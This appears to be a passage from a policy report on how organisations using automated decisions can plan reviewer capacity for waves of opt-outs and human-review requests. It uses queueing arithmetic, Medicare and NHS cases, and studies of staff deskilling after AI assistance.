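Opinion surveys are a poor guide to how many people will refuse. *Down with AI doom* (Devlin, 2026) cites research at King's College London that confirms public resistance to AI in the UK, but people who resent a system may still never fill in a form. *NHS patient data sharing* (Which?, 2021) reports a survey in which 40 per cent of people who hadn't heard of the NHS scheme said they would now want to opt out. Computer Weekly reported in late July that about 20 million adults in England were unaware of the scheme's scope. If 40 per cent of them had opted out, there would have been roughly 8 million refusals, but the national total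 of opt-outs rose by only about 260,000 between the end of June and November. The government had paused the scheme by then, which removed the urgency, but that probably doesn't explain all of a thirtyfold gap.

Many people do not know what they can refuse, and others give up because refusing takes too much effort. *SoK* (Birrell, Rodolitz and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 270 papers on internet privacy laws. Between 31 and 61 per cent of Californians could correctly say whether the right to opt out of data sales covered a given behaviour, depending on the behaviour. Extra clicks and forms significantly reduced opt-outs. Removing the refuse button from the first page of a cookie banner raised acceptance by 20 to 30 percentage points. In interviews cited by the review, some large companies reported fewer than 100 requests a year from people wanting to see their data, and some had only four or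 five staff with the access needed to answer.

A low opt-out rate may therefore reflect a badly designed form more than public satisfaction. The draft rule that Behnke and colleagues costed required opting out of ADMT to be easy and take few steps, so a business that replaces a confusing form to comply with such a rule may raise its normal opt-out rate.

People also consider what they might lose by refusing. Texas parents risk $50. Air passengers who refused the scanner had to accept a pat-down, which many disliked more. A benefit claimant may fear a delayed payment, and a job applicant may fear looking difficult. Appeals against denied health coverage in the United States are also rare, as a later section discusses. The hiring section describes an experiment in which applicants could choose between an AI interviewer and a person. That experiment is a better guide to what people prefer when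 they have little to lose by choosing.

### Why requests arrive together

A surge usually needs an event that reaches many people at once and a reason to act quickly. The NHS scheme had both. openDemocracy's *Millions opt out of England’s health data-sharing plan* reports that NHS Digital introduced the scheme with little publicity and gave patients six weeks to opt out, and that campaign groups then raised the alarm and threatened legal action. NHS Digital had chosen the deadline itself. Churchill's letter removed it in July, allowing patients to opt out at any time, but most of the surge had passed by then.

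Even a national event can affect some places far more than others. Tazare and colleagues found that during June 2021 the share of patients opting out rose by 14 per cent in Blackpool and by 220 per cent in Leicester. An organisation that assigns reviewers by region could have one office overwhelmed while the others have spare time.

An authorised agent can cause a surge in opt-outs even without a scandal. The draft California rules let people opt out through an agent who has their signed permission. The agent handles the form, so clients don't have to learn the procedure or spend time on it, and the agent can file all their requests on the same day. Dallas did something similar for its pupils. In 2023 Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, launched Permission Slip, an app that sends companies data requests on users' behalf. A union could send opt-out requests for members whose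 employer uses software to schedule or assess them.

Software that drafts appeals also makes it easier to request human review. In 2016 The Guardian reported that DoNotPay, a chatbot that helped people contest parking tickets in London and New York, had handled 250,000 cases in 21 months and won 160,000, according to its creator. DoNotPay asked set questions, whereas a current language model can read a rejection letter, identify the grounds for review and write a request specific to the case. The applicant spends a few minutes, while the reviewer still has to read the evidence. Colorado's reported bar on AI assistance for reviewers would increase this imbalance.

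Researchers have studied two other ways for people to act together against an AI system. In a data strike, people withhold or delete their data to make a company's models worse. In *Data Strikes* (2019), Vincent, Hecht and Sen simulated strikes against recommender systems and concluded that they could be effective. In algorithmic collective action, people keep supplying data but agree to alter it to steer what the model learns. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023), Hardt and colleagues tested this on tens of thousands of freelancers' CVs and found that a small fraction of users could considerably influence a classifier.

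Both methods target the model. Collective opt-out uses up staff time instead, which probably takes fewer people. A modest withdrawal of data may do little harm to a model or study. In Tazare and colleagues' hypothetical study of 10 million adults, the chance of detecting a real rise in a rare cancer falls only from 80 to 78 per cent if 5 per cent of people opt out at random. But if 5 per cent of people asked for human review, a team with enough reviewers for 1 per cent would have five times as many cases as it could handle. The research on data strikes shows that people could gain something by coordinating, but not that they would organise requests for review.

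### How correlation changes the numbers

Suppose *n* people can ask for a human decision in a given week, and each does so with probability *p*. The average number of requests is *np*. How much the weekly number varies depends on whether people act independently.

Count each person as 1 if they ask and 0 if they don't. One person's choice has variance *p*(1−*p*). If the correlation between any two people's choices is *c*, their covariance is *cp*(1−*p*). Adding up *n* variances and *n*(*n*−1) covariances gives:

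variance = *np*(1−*p*)[1 + (*n*−1)*c*]

For 20,000 people and a probability of 1 per cent, the average is 200 requests a week. If people act independently, the correlation *c* is zero and the standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the average, is about 14. More than 250 requests should then arrive in a single week about once in several decades. The standard deviation rises to about 64 if *c* is 0.001, and to about 200 if *c* is 0.01.

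A correlation of 0.01 between two particular people would be too small to notice, but it has a large effect across 20,000 people because they form about 200 million pairs. Equivalently, everyone's probability of refusing changes together from week to week, typically by about one percentage point either side of its 1 per cent average.

If people act independently, the number who decline becomes more predictable as the number of people grows. Its standard deviation falls from 7 per cent of the average with 20,000 people to 0.7 per cent with 2 million. But if their decisions have a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation stays at about 100 per cent of the average however many people there are.

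The formula shows that surges are possible, but not how large or frequent they would be. A correlation of 0.01 could mean that half of all weeks bring almost no requests and the other half bring about 400. It could also mean 49 weeks of about 170 requests and then one of about 1,600. Both patterns have the same average and almost the same standard deviation, but an organisation that could cope with the first might fail badly in the second.

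An organisation can estimate *c* from its own records by taking the variance of its weekly counts, dividing by *np*(1−*p*), subtracting 1, and dividing by *n*−1. If the standard deviation in the example were 40, *c* would be about 0.00035. But the estimate will be too low if the records cover a year without a scandal or campaign. For example, nobody could have predicted the number of NHS opt-outs in June 2021 from the 260 in June 2018.

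### Setting the two rates

To estimate the normal rate, an organisation needs at least a year of weekly counts, kept separately for opt-outs and reviews. It should divide each count by the number of people who could have made that kind of request, to avoid the TSA's problem with the wrong total. It can then show a clearer notice and a simpler form to a random sample for a few weeks. If 1 per cent of people normally make a request but 3 per cent of the sample do, the organisation should plan for 3 per cent once everyone has the new notice and form.

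The organisation could use NHS opt-out figures to estimate the severe rate, but two ways of doing so give very different results. New opt-outs in June 2021 were about twelve and a half times those in May. Applying that increase to a normal week of 200 requests gives 2,500 requests in a week. However, the June opt-outs came from only about 2.2 per cent of registered patients, and the same share of 20,000 people is 440 requests over a whole month. The NHS figures are therefore useful mainly as a check on an estimate made another way.

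An estimate is better if it starts with a specific event. Suppose a newspaper reports that a system has wrongly rejected people, and 20,000 people are entitled to ask for review. If half of them hear the story and 10 per cent of those act, there will be 1,000 requests, of which 700 will come in the first week if 70 per cent arrive that quickly. If an agent makes filing so easy that 30 per cent act, the first week will bring 2,100. These percentages are guesses, but the organisation can write each one down, debate it, and replace it when it has evidence. It should also check how far back people can challenge decisions, because a report of an old fault may prompt requests from everyone the system rejected last year.

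### Whether mass refusal is too unlikely to plan for

A manager might reasonably object that these preparations are for something that hardly ever happens, and there is some evidence for this. No known wave of refusals has overwhelmed human review of an automated system, National Opt-Out Day failed, and most people who say they would refuse never do.

But the record is short, because the UK's rules are new and those in California and Colorado do not yet apply. Few people have had these rights, and fewer have had an agent or a language model to help them exercise these rights. England's health service had two waves of opt-outs in seven years, which is not a negligible rate. Even an event with a 3 per cent chance each year has about a 26 per cent chance of happening at least once in ten years.

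Planning also costs much less than hiring. An organisation can use a few days of staff time to estimate its severe rate, write a procedure and decide whom it would call on. The Health and Social Care Information Centre had to start designing a procedure after hundreds of thousands of people had already objected.

The objection is stronger against paying a large team to wait for a surge, especially where the law allows a late answer and delay does people little harm. It is weaker for a benefits office, where people may have no money to live on until someone reviews their case.

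## Calculating how many reviewers a wave of refusals would need

Once an organisation has estimated its normal and severe rates of requests, it can use simple arithmetic to check whether its reviewers would cope. The example throughout is an invented benefits agency.

The agency makes 20,000 decisions a week. It once employed 500 caseworkers, who decided 40 cases each. Software now makes the decisions and only 50 caseworkers remain. They can still complete 40 reviews each, or 2,000 a week, but 1,600 of those are routine exceptions, which are cases the software refers to a person. Six quantities describe the agency's position:

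- The arrival rate is the number of requests for a human decision that come in each week. It is normally 200, or 1 per cent of decisions.
- Handling time is the staff time one review takes. A caseworker who completes 40 in a 35-hour week spends 52.5 minutes on each.
- Utilisation is the share of reviewers' time already taken up. With 1,600 exceptions and 200 requests, it is 1,800 out of 2,000, or 90 per cent.
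- The backlog is the number of requests received and not yet decided. It starts at zero.
- Fallback capacity is what remains after the routine exceptions, which is 400 reviews a week.
- The coverage ratio is fallback capacity divided by automated decisions: 400 out of 20,000, or 2 per cent.

The coverage ratio is the largest share of people who could refuse week after week without the backlog growing indefinitely. This agency already uses half of it.

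### How a backlog grows and clears

Each week the backlog changes by the number of requests that arrive minus the number that reviewers complete. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for routing AI output to human reviewers, uses the same rule but counts hours of review time instead of requests.

Suppose a scandal raises requests for human review from 200 a week (1 per cent of decisions) to 3,000 a week (15 per cent) for four weeks. Reviewers complete 400 a week, so the backlog grows by 2,600 a week and reaches 10,400. Requests then return to 200 a week. The time needed to clear the backlog is its size divided by the difference between weekly completions and new requests. Here that is 10,400 divided by 200, or another 52 weeks.

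If reviewers take requests in order, someone who asks today waits for the backlog divided by 400.

| End of week | New requests that week | Completed | Backlog | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 400 | 2,600 | 46 days |
| 2 | 3,000 | 400 | 5,200 | 91 days |
| 3 | 3,000 | 400 | 7,800 | 137 days |
| 4 | 3,000 | 400 | 10,400 | 182 days |
| 30 | 200 | 400 | 5,200 | 91 days |
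| 56 | 200 | 400 | 0 | None |

If the agency has 45 days to answer, as a deployer in Colorado reportedly does, it starts to miss the deadline for new requests about one week into the wave and keeps missing it until 39 weeks after the wave ends. About 16,900 people get a late answer. About 7,800 of them asked after the wave, when requests had returned to their ordinary rate.

The usual performance figures would not show this at first. A request that reviewers finish at the end of week four has waited about 24 days, well within the deadline, but one that arrives that day will wait 182 days. An agency that reports only the average age of completed cases will therefore notice the delay late. It should also publish the backlog divided by weekly completions.

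Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, had a real backlog of this kind. Its hearings office could decide about 72,000 appeals in the 2014 fiscal year and received 474,063, according to HHS's *The Medicare Appeals Process*, a primer from the Department of Health and Human Services. By the end of fiscal 2015 the office had 884,017 appeals pending. HHS estimated that it would need 11 years to clear them if no more arrived, but more were arriving, at about three times the rate the office could decide them. On those figures the backlog would never have cleared. (The count also included 215,863 appeals that HHS had settled but not yet removed from the system. Without them, the estimate falls to about nine years.)

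AHRA, an association of medical imaging managers, reported that Medicare appeals decided in fiscal 2015 took an average of 547 days. That was far longer than the 90-day target, but also far shorter than the wait that the backlog implied for a new appeal. The appellants, many of them health-care companies, were disputing payment and coverage decisions, so the case is evidence about queues but not about how many people refuse AI.

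### Why waits rise steeply near full utilisation

Even without a wave, people wait longer as reviewers' spare time shrinks. The simplest queue model has one reviewer. Someone who makes a request finds, on average, *L* requests ahead of them, including the one the reviewer is working on. If each takes an average handling time *h*, the person's total time in the system is:

*T* = *h*(*L* + 1)

A general result called Little's law links the number of requests in the system to the time each spends there: *L* is the arrival rate multiplied by *T*. The arrival rate multiplied by *h* is the utilisation, *u*. Substituting gives *T* = *h* + *uT*, and therefore:

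*T* = *h* / (1 − *u*)

At 50 per cent utilisation, a request spends twice its handling time in the system. This rises to 5 times at 80 per cent, 10 times at 90 per cent and 20 times at 95 per cent. Going from 80 to 95 per cent adds less than a fifth to the reviewer's workload but quadruples the time each request spends in the system, because a reviewer cannot save up quiet hours for later. When several requests happen to arrive together, the reviewer can catch up only in time that would otherwise have been idle, and at 95 per cent there is very little of it.

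The model assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that handling times vary widely around their average (following an exponential distribution), that the reviewer takes requests in order, and that nobody gives up waiting. Its result is a long-run average, which exists only if utilisation is below 100 per cent. During the agency's wave, utilisation is 230 per cent and the formula gives a meaningless negative number, so the backlog rule is needed instead.

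Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula that drops the assumption about handling times. The average wait before a review begins is:

*u* / (1 − *u*) × (1 + *c*²) / 2 × *h*

Here *c* is the standard deviation of handling times divided by their average. If *c* is 1, adding the time for the review itself to the wait gives the simple formula again. If every review takes the same time, *c* is 0 and the wait is half as long as when *c* is 1. Irregular arrivals make waits longer. Medicare appeals were far from independent of one another. HHS found that five of more than 20,000 appellants filed over 40 per cent of the appeals in fiscal 2015. Correlation among people's choices, described in the previous section, also makes waits longer.

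For a deadline of several weeks, though, the steady-state wait matters little. At 95 per cent utilisation, it is 20 times 52.5 minutes, which is 17.5 hours, or half a working week. With 50 reviewers sharing one queue at 90 per cent, the average wait before a review starts is only a few minutes. High utilisation should worry the agency because it slows recovery. The time to clear a backlog is its size divided by spare capacity, which is total capacity multiplied by (1 − *u*), so the clearing time has the same small number in its denominator as the steady-state wait. A backlog of 10,400 takes 52 weeks to clear at a normal utilisation of 90 per cent, but would take 26 weeks at 80 per cent and 104 at 95.

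### Whether 40 reviews a week is realistic

American unemployment insurance is a good check, because states report how much staff time each kind of work takes. The nearest equivalent to the agency's reviews is a "nonmonetary determination", in which an official decides an eligibility question other than past earnings, such as whether someone left a job voluntarily. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Backup Material for Workload Allocation* gives a median of 50.1 minutes per determination across 53 states and territories. The median staff year is about 1,728 hours, or 33 hours a week once leave is counted. At that rate, one person would complete just under 40 determinations a week.

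So the assumption is reasonable for a typical office, but reported times vary widely, from 12 minutes per determination in Alabama to 210 in Colorado and 288 in the US Virgin Islands. Some of this variation is probably due to differences in what states count as one determination. An agency should time its own cases before relying on another's figure.

Appeals take far longer, with a median of 199 minutes and a range from 75 to 642. If human review is more like an appeal than a first decision, a caseworker will complete about 10 reviews a week.

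Budgets can also assume a faster pace than staff achieve. States' own timings implied a need for 16,228 staff years in fiscal 2026, but the expected funding covered 12,558, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 15-25* (2025). The department therefore reduced the minutes it allowed for most states' work. The national totals in the department's *FY 2026 Allocation* (2025) imply that each funded staff member would have to complete about 47 determinations a week. If the invented agency's figure of 2,000 reviews a week came from a budget with the same proportional shortfall, its staff would actually complete about 1,550. That would not cover even its 1,600 routine exceptions, so its true coverage ratio would be zero.

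### More reviewers or shorter reviews

To keep up with the wave as it happens, the agency needs to complete 1,600 exceptions and 3,000 requests a week. At 40 reviews each, that would take 115 reviewers instead of 50, or the existing 50 could cut handling time from 52.5 minutes per review to about 23.

That second figure assumes reviewers also hurry the routine exceptions. If exceptions still take 52.5 minutes, the 400 spare reviews amount to 350 hours, or 7 minutes for each of the 3,000 requests. A later section covers how such haste affects the quality of decisions.

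The agency doesn't have to keep up every week, however. It has to answer each request within 45 days, or about 6.4 weeks, so it can let a backlog build and work through it afterwards. If a wave lasts *w* weeks and the deadline is *d* weeks, reviewers have *w* + *d* weeks to complete everything that arrives in *w*. Starting with no backlog, the agency needs:

coverage ratio = refusal rate × *w* / (*w* + *d*)

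For a refusal rate of 15 per cent over four weeks, the answer is about 5.8 per cent, or 1,151 requests a week. That requires 69 reviewers, so the agency is 19 short instead of 65. With 50 reviewers, it could meet the deadline by shortening all reviews to 38 minutes, or only the requested ones to 18 minutes. With no changes, it could cope with a four-week wave if about 5 per cent of people refused.

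A long deadline therefore lets the agency manage with far fewer reviewers, but it makes claimants wait longer. With 69 reviewers, the last person in the wave waits 44 days.

The agency could also reduce its other work. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) describes a system that refers fewer uncertain cases to people when reviewers are scarce, but makes more mistakes as a result. Halving the routine exceptions would raise fallback capacity from 400 to 1,200 cases a week, enough to meet the deadline without hiring anyone. But the software would then decide 800 cases a week that it used to refer, and those claimants would probably never know that a person would otherwise have decided their case.

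Capping the hours reviewers work on requests protects the time they give to each case. However, *Flow-by-Flow* points out that a cap does not limit the wait, because requests above it stay in the queue.

### Hiring after the wave begins

Suppose the agency starts recruiting 65 reviewers on the first day of the wave and needs six months to hire and train them. When they start work in week 26, the backlog has fallen from 10,400 to 6,000, and more than 12,000 people have missed the deadline. The enlarged team of 115 clears the remaining backlog in just over two weeks, after which the agency has enough work for only 45 reviewers.

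Without the recruits, about 4,000 more people would get late answers. But the agency would have done better with 19 extra reviewers on the first day than with 65 in the seventh month. Hiring can meet a lasting rise in requests, but for a short wave the agency has to rely on people it can call on within days.

The Office of Medicare Hearings and Appeals also hired late. Appeals rose from 1,250 a week in January 2012 to more than 15,000 a week in November 2013, according to AHRA. In its fiscal 2019 budget request, the office was still proposing to expand from 92 judges' teams to as many as 198, which would help match its capacity to incoming work for the first time in over eight years. Porter (2018) reported in August 2018 that Congress had provided more money and that the office planned to hire about 80 judges and expected to catch up during fiscal 2022.

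The backlog did mostly clear. The American Hospital Association (AHA), whose lawsuit had led a court to set annual targets, reported that pending appeals had fallen from 426,594 to 60,062 by the end of fiscal 2021. The judges' work doesn't explain the whole drop, because by then only about 8,000 new appeals were arriving each quarter, and HHS had also removed cases through settlements.

### If only people with an adverse outcome may ask

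The example so far lets anyone refuse, but under a law like Colorado's, only people with an adverse outcome can ask for review. In fiscal 2015, Medicare denied 10 per cent of claims, and 3 per cent of those denials led to an appeal. At those rates, the agency would turn down 2,000 of its 20,000 cases each week, and 60 people would normally ask for review.

If 15 per cent of the people the agency turns down ask for human review, it receives 300 requests a week. It can complete 400, so no lasting backlog forms. In a four-week wave, it can meet the 45-day deadline as long as no more than about 52 per cent ask. If everyone asked, the backlog would reach 6,400 and the last person would wait 16 weeks.

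Two things could remove most of this advantage. One is a right to challenge old decisions. The agency turns down 104,000 people a year. If a news story led a tenth of them to ask for a review within four weeks, the last would wait about 22 weeks, nearly as long as in the original wave.

The other is handling time. People who have lost will often bring new evidence and arguments, so a review may take as long as an unemployment appeal. If each review takes 199 minutes, the agency's 350 spare hours are enough for only 106 reviews a week. With 300 requests a week during the wave, the last person would wait 51 days, which is past the deadline. The agency would start missing the deadline once about 14 per cent of the people it turns down ask for a review. Unemployment appeals usually include a hearing, so a review on paper should be quicker, but how much quicker matters more to this calculation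 than almost anything else the agency could measure.

### What the example omits

Some people withdraw. If a fifth of the 10,400 people waiting at the end of the wave withdrew, the backlog would clear in 42 weeks instead of 52. An agency shouldn't count the faster clearance as good performance, since some of those who withdrew were probably entitled to a different answer. It should also record withdrawals separately from decisions. Medicare's hearings office counted 123,765 appeals as processed in fiscal 2015, but about a third of them were closed under a settlement with hospitals.

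People also contact the agency again while they wait. Suppose everyone in the backlog phones once every four weeks and each call takes five minutes. With 10,400 people waiting, the calls take 217 hours a week. If the reviewers answer them, only 133 of their 350 spare hours remain, enough for about 150 reviews. But 200 new requests arrive each week, so the backlog keeps growing after the wave has ended. A separate team to answer the phone, or a web page showing each person's place in the queue, may be the cheapest way for the agency to add review capacity.

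People who request human review may have harder cases than average. If their reviews take 70 minutes instead of 52.5, the team completes 300 requests a week instead of 400. The peak backlog barely changes, at 10,800, but clearing it takes 108 weeks. Recovery takes twice as long when each case takes a third longer, because the backlog shrinks each week only by the small difference between completed and new requests. Staff turnover can also reduce this difference. If five of the 50 reviewers leave and nobody replaces them, fallback capacity falls to 200 a week, exactly the normal rate of requests, and the backlog never shrinks. Replacements take up experienced colleagues' time while they learn.

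The example also assumes that reviewers stay just as fast and accurate however long the queue gets. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) makes a similar assumption and acknowledges it as a limitation, since tired people may work more slowly or make more mistakes as cases pile up.

AI tools that shorten preparation can reduce the number of reviewers needed, where the law allows reviewers to use them. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, tested two such tools on asylum cases. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that summaries of interview transcripts saved decision-makers 23 minutes per case, or 32 per cent of the time they spent reviewing transcripts, and that a search tool saved 37 minutes on finding policy information. The pilots were small, and staff logged their own time. The 23-minute saving also does not account for the time specialists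 spent checking every summary beforehand and removing the 9 per cent they found inaccurate or incomplete.

Cutting the agency's whole handling time by 32 per cent would bring it to 36 minutes, just short enough for 50 reviewers to meet the deadline. But a tool usually speeds up only one part of a case. If that part were half the work, the same percentage cut to it would reduce handling time only to 44 minutes, and the agency would miss the deadline.

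Nevada's unemployment appeals show the same difference between staff time for one task and staff time for a whole case. The Nevada Independent reported that staff took three hours on average to review a hearing and write the decision. In its article *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, officials said a Google tool could produce a ruling in five minutes, and a person would need another 10 to 30 minutes to check it. If so, reviewing and writing would take at least four-fifths less time. But staff time for a whole appeal in Nevada averaged 468 minutes in the federal tables, so the total would fall by only about a third.

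Mistakes that reviewers miss can cancel out the time saved by AI help. Bartolucci and Vivo show that such help can reduce the average time per case and still lengthen the queue if a few cases come back needing a lot of work. Suppose one reviewer takes exactly 52.5 minutes per case unaided. With a drafting tool, each case takes 30 minutes, but one in twenty comes back and takes another five hours, so the average is 45 minutes. By their formula, if the unaided reviewer was busy 80 per cent of the time, the tool raises the average wait from 105 minutes to 153. If the reviewer was busy 95 per cent of the time, it cuts the wait from about 500 minutes to 307, because saving time on each case shortens the queue more when the reviewer is busier. An agency could therefore find that the tool lengthens waits in ordinary weeks but shortens them in a wave, provided the returned cases don't all arrive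 when the backlog is at its worst.

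## Checking whether staff can still decide without the AI

The invented agency's 50 caseworkers can complete 2,000 reviews a week only if all 50 can still decide a case without the AI. The idea that automation might take this ability away goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). The paper discusses industrial plants and aircraft, where a machine ran the process and an operator was supposed to take over when something went wrong.

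Bainbridge pointed out that skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may have become an inexperienced one. Operators also learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, which classroom teaching cannot replace. And they have to take over when the process is already behaving strangely and needs more skill than usual. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice.

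Casework is more forgiving than control-room work because reviewers have days to decide and many of the people who opt out have ordinary cases. But caseworkers' skills can fade in the same way, and an organisation can lose its fallback capacity in several other ways.

### Posts cut or never filled

An organisation may dismiss staff when it automates, as Michigan's unemployment agency did, or it may stop replacing people who leave, which attracts less attention than layoffs. White-collar hiring in the United States has slowed, and young workers have suffered most, according to ThePrint's *A college degree no longer helps you find a job faster*. But a general slowdown doesn't show that caseworkers' posts are going unfilled, or that AI is the reason.

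Klarna, a Swedish payments firm, is the best-known company to reconsider replacing staff with AI. In 2024 it said its chatbot did the work of 700 customer service agents, and that December it said it had hired nobody for a year. By May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, was telling Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had led to "lower quality", and that customers should always be able to reach a person. The reversal was smaller than the headlines suggested. Ivanova (2025) reports in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* that the company had taken on two freelance agents at that point, was still not replacing employees who left, and described itself as "very much still AI-first".

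Klarna also still had people to do the work. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that it was outsourcing work to a few thousand human agents, and hoped to replace them eventually with the new freelancers. The case shows that a firm can misjudge how much human service its customers want, but it doesn't show that a firm can lose the ability to provide that service. Klarna could also recruit easily, and Siemiatkowski suggested that some of its own customers might do the job, whereas a benefits agency cannot ask claimants to decide one another's claims.

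To detect this kind of loss, an assessor should compare how many people decide cases from the original papers now with how many did before automation. Job titles are a poor guide, because someone still called a caseworker may now spend the week answering the phone.

### Skills that staff no longer practise

The most discussed field evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 four Polish centres introduced AI that highlights suspected growths, and from then on they used it on some days but not others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared 795 colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the AI arrived with 648 that the same 19 doctors performed without it in the three months after. The share in which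 the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors had nearly 28 years of experience on average.

The study was observational, and the AI was not the only thing that changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that the doctors might have found less because they were busier and more tired. Osmani also questioned whether anyone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and asked whether the doctors had changed their habits instead.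 A patient examined without AI would be no better off either way, but the remedy might differ, because a reminder may be enough to correct a habit, while regaining a lost skill takes practice.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists other published objections. The patients differed before and after, nobody recorded how long the doctors spent looking, and two secondary measures did not fall significantly. One of those measures, the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy, dropped from 0.54 to 0.43. That is about as steep a fall as in the main result and narrowly missed statistical significance, so it supports the critics less than they suggest. The number of advanced adenomas did not fall, so if the doctors were missing growths, they were probably the less dangerous ones.

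A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3 per cent of examinations before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 per cent before AI to 39.5 per cent with it, then fell to 36.3 per cent afterwards, but the change from the first phase to the last was not significant after adjusting for differences between patients. The trial could have missed a modest effect, partly because three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase.

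Pedersen and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the difference. Their doctors had stopped using AI altogether by the final phase, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, so any loss of skill may be temporary. If that is right, the Polish result is more relevant to opt-outs, because a caseworker may decide one claim unaided and then go back to using the system's scores for everyone else. The Norwegian trial is closer to a long outage, when nobody has the AI.

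Alternating between working with and without AI does not always do harm, though. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) summarises a three-year study of 53 doctors who performed 4,712 colonoscopies, some with AI and some without. Doctors who already had high detection rates kept improving in their examinations without AI, and the others showed no significant change. Pedersen and colleagues note that doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI.

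Experiments can isolate the effect of AI better, but most last only minutes and involve people with no professional skill to lose. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the second, the researchers analysed results from 585 people solving a series of fraction problems. About half had an AI assistant but lost it without warning before the last three problems. They solved 71 per cent of those three, compared with 77 per cent for people who had never had it. People who said they had mostly asked the assistant for answers solved 65 per cent, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so this last difference doesn't prove that asking for answers lowered their scores, although both groups had scored about the same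 in a test beforehand.

Other experiments have had mixed results. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who requested AI help with logic puzzles did worse after the help ended. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study by Bastani and colleagues in which unrestricted AI help left high-school pupils worse at mathematics on their own, while a tutor designed to guide them largely avoided the harm. It also cites Karny and colleagues, who detected neither a loss of skill nor any learning.

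Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem to solve with or without AI, then had them all answer questions about it without AI. People who had used AI did no worse, and those with less education did slightly better, by 0.17 standard deviations. Because the questions covered only the problem they had just worked on, the result suggests that AI-assisted staff could explain a case they had handled, which is useful in a review, but not that they could decide the next one alone.

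The evidence is too mixed to support the claim in a World Economic Forum opinion piece that "in many cases today" the people overseeing AI could no longer do the work themselves. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed the medical studies and concluded that they don't establish how much skill people lose or for how long. The results of Liu and colleagues' experiment do suggest checking whether staff form their own view before they see the machine's answer.

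An assessor can ask each reviewer how many cases they decided last month before seeing the AI's score. At the invented agency, each caseworker handles about 32 routine exceptions a week. That is plenty of practice if they work from the evidence, but only on unusual cases, so they may have forgotten what an ordinary one looks like.

### No junior staff learning the work

Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would not have those skills. An experienced reviewer who is out of practice may recover their skills with some refresher work, but one who has only ever worked with the AI has to learn the job from the start.

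There is some evidence that people learn less when AI does the task for them. *Brainrot* (2026) summarises an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice programmers. Those who had AI help understood concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, especially if they used it passively. Employers may also be offering fewer chances to learn. ThePrint reports research from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland showing that young American graduates now find work at about the same rate as young people who only finished high school. This is weak evidence that offices have stopped training caseworkers, since the figures cover every kind of job and hiring can slow for many reasons.

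An organisation can keep every post filled for years while losing the staff who can decide without the AI. Suppose all 50 of the agency's caseworkers learned the job before the software arrived, a tenth of those remaining leave each year, and their replacements know only how to work with the software's output. About 30 of the original group are left after five years, and 27 after six. To meet the 45-day deadline in the four-week wave described earlier, the agency had to complete 1,151 requests a week, which takes 29 people. By the end of the sixth year, unless some of the newer staff could decide unaided, it would miss the deadline even if it had filled every post and borrowed 19 more people to help with the routine exceptions.

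The assessor should compare employees' start dates with the date the AI system went live, then sit beside the most recently qualified caseworker while they decide a claim without the AI.

### Withdrawn procedures, thin files and vendor contracts

Staff who can decide a case still need a way to record the decision and put it into effect. When an organisation retires its old case-management software, it may lose the only screens where staff could enter an income by hand or release a payment. Paper forms become useless more gradually, because nobody updates them when the rules change. Bainbridge saw a similar danger in control rooms, where operators who had practised only on computer displays might struggle if the displays failed in an emergency. She also warned that written procedures cannot cover everything, so operators need to understand the process well enough to fill the gaps.

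Staff may not know which steps of their work depend on AI until they try to work without it. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), researchers had knowledge workers go four days without language models and keep diaries, to find the gaps that appeared. An assessor can learn a good deal by having a caseworker take a single claim from application to a test payment with the scoring service off, and noting each point where the caseworker gets stuck. A manual form that predates the last rule change is also a bad sign.

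A reviewer cannot reconsider a decision from a file that contains only a score. A system might read a payslip, extract one number and never store the document, or fetch data from another agency and keep only the result. The organisation may have a good reason for this, since data protection law discourages keeping personal data longer than necessary. But the reviewer then has to ask the person to send everything again, which lengthens the wait, and some people will no longer have the documents. Colorado's statute requires reviewers to consider relevant primary evidence that is "available", so a deployer that kept none might argue that it had none to consider. To check, the assessor can draw 20 recent files at random, hide the score and everything derived from it, and count how many lack something a reviewer would need.

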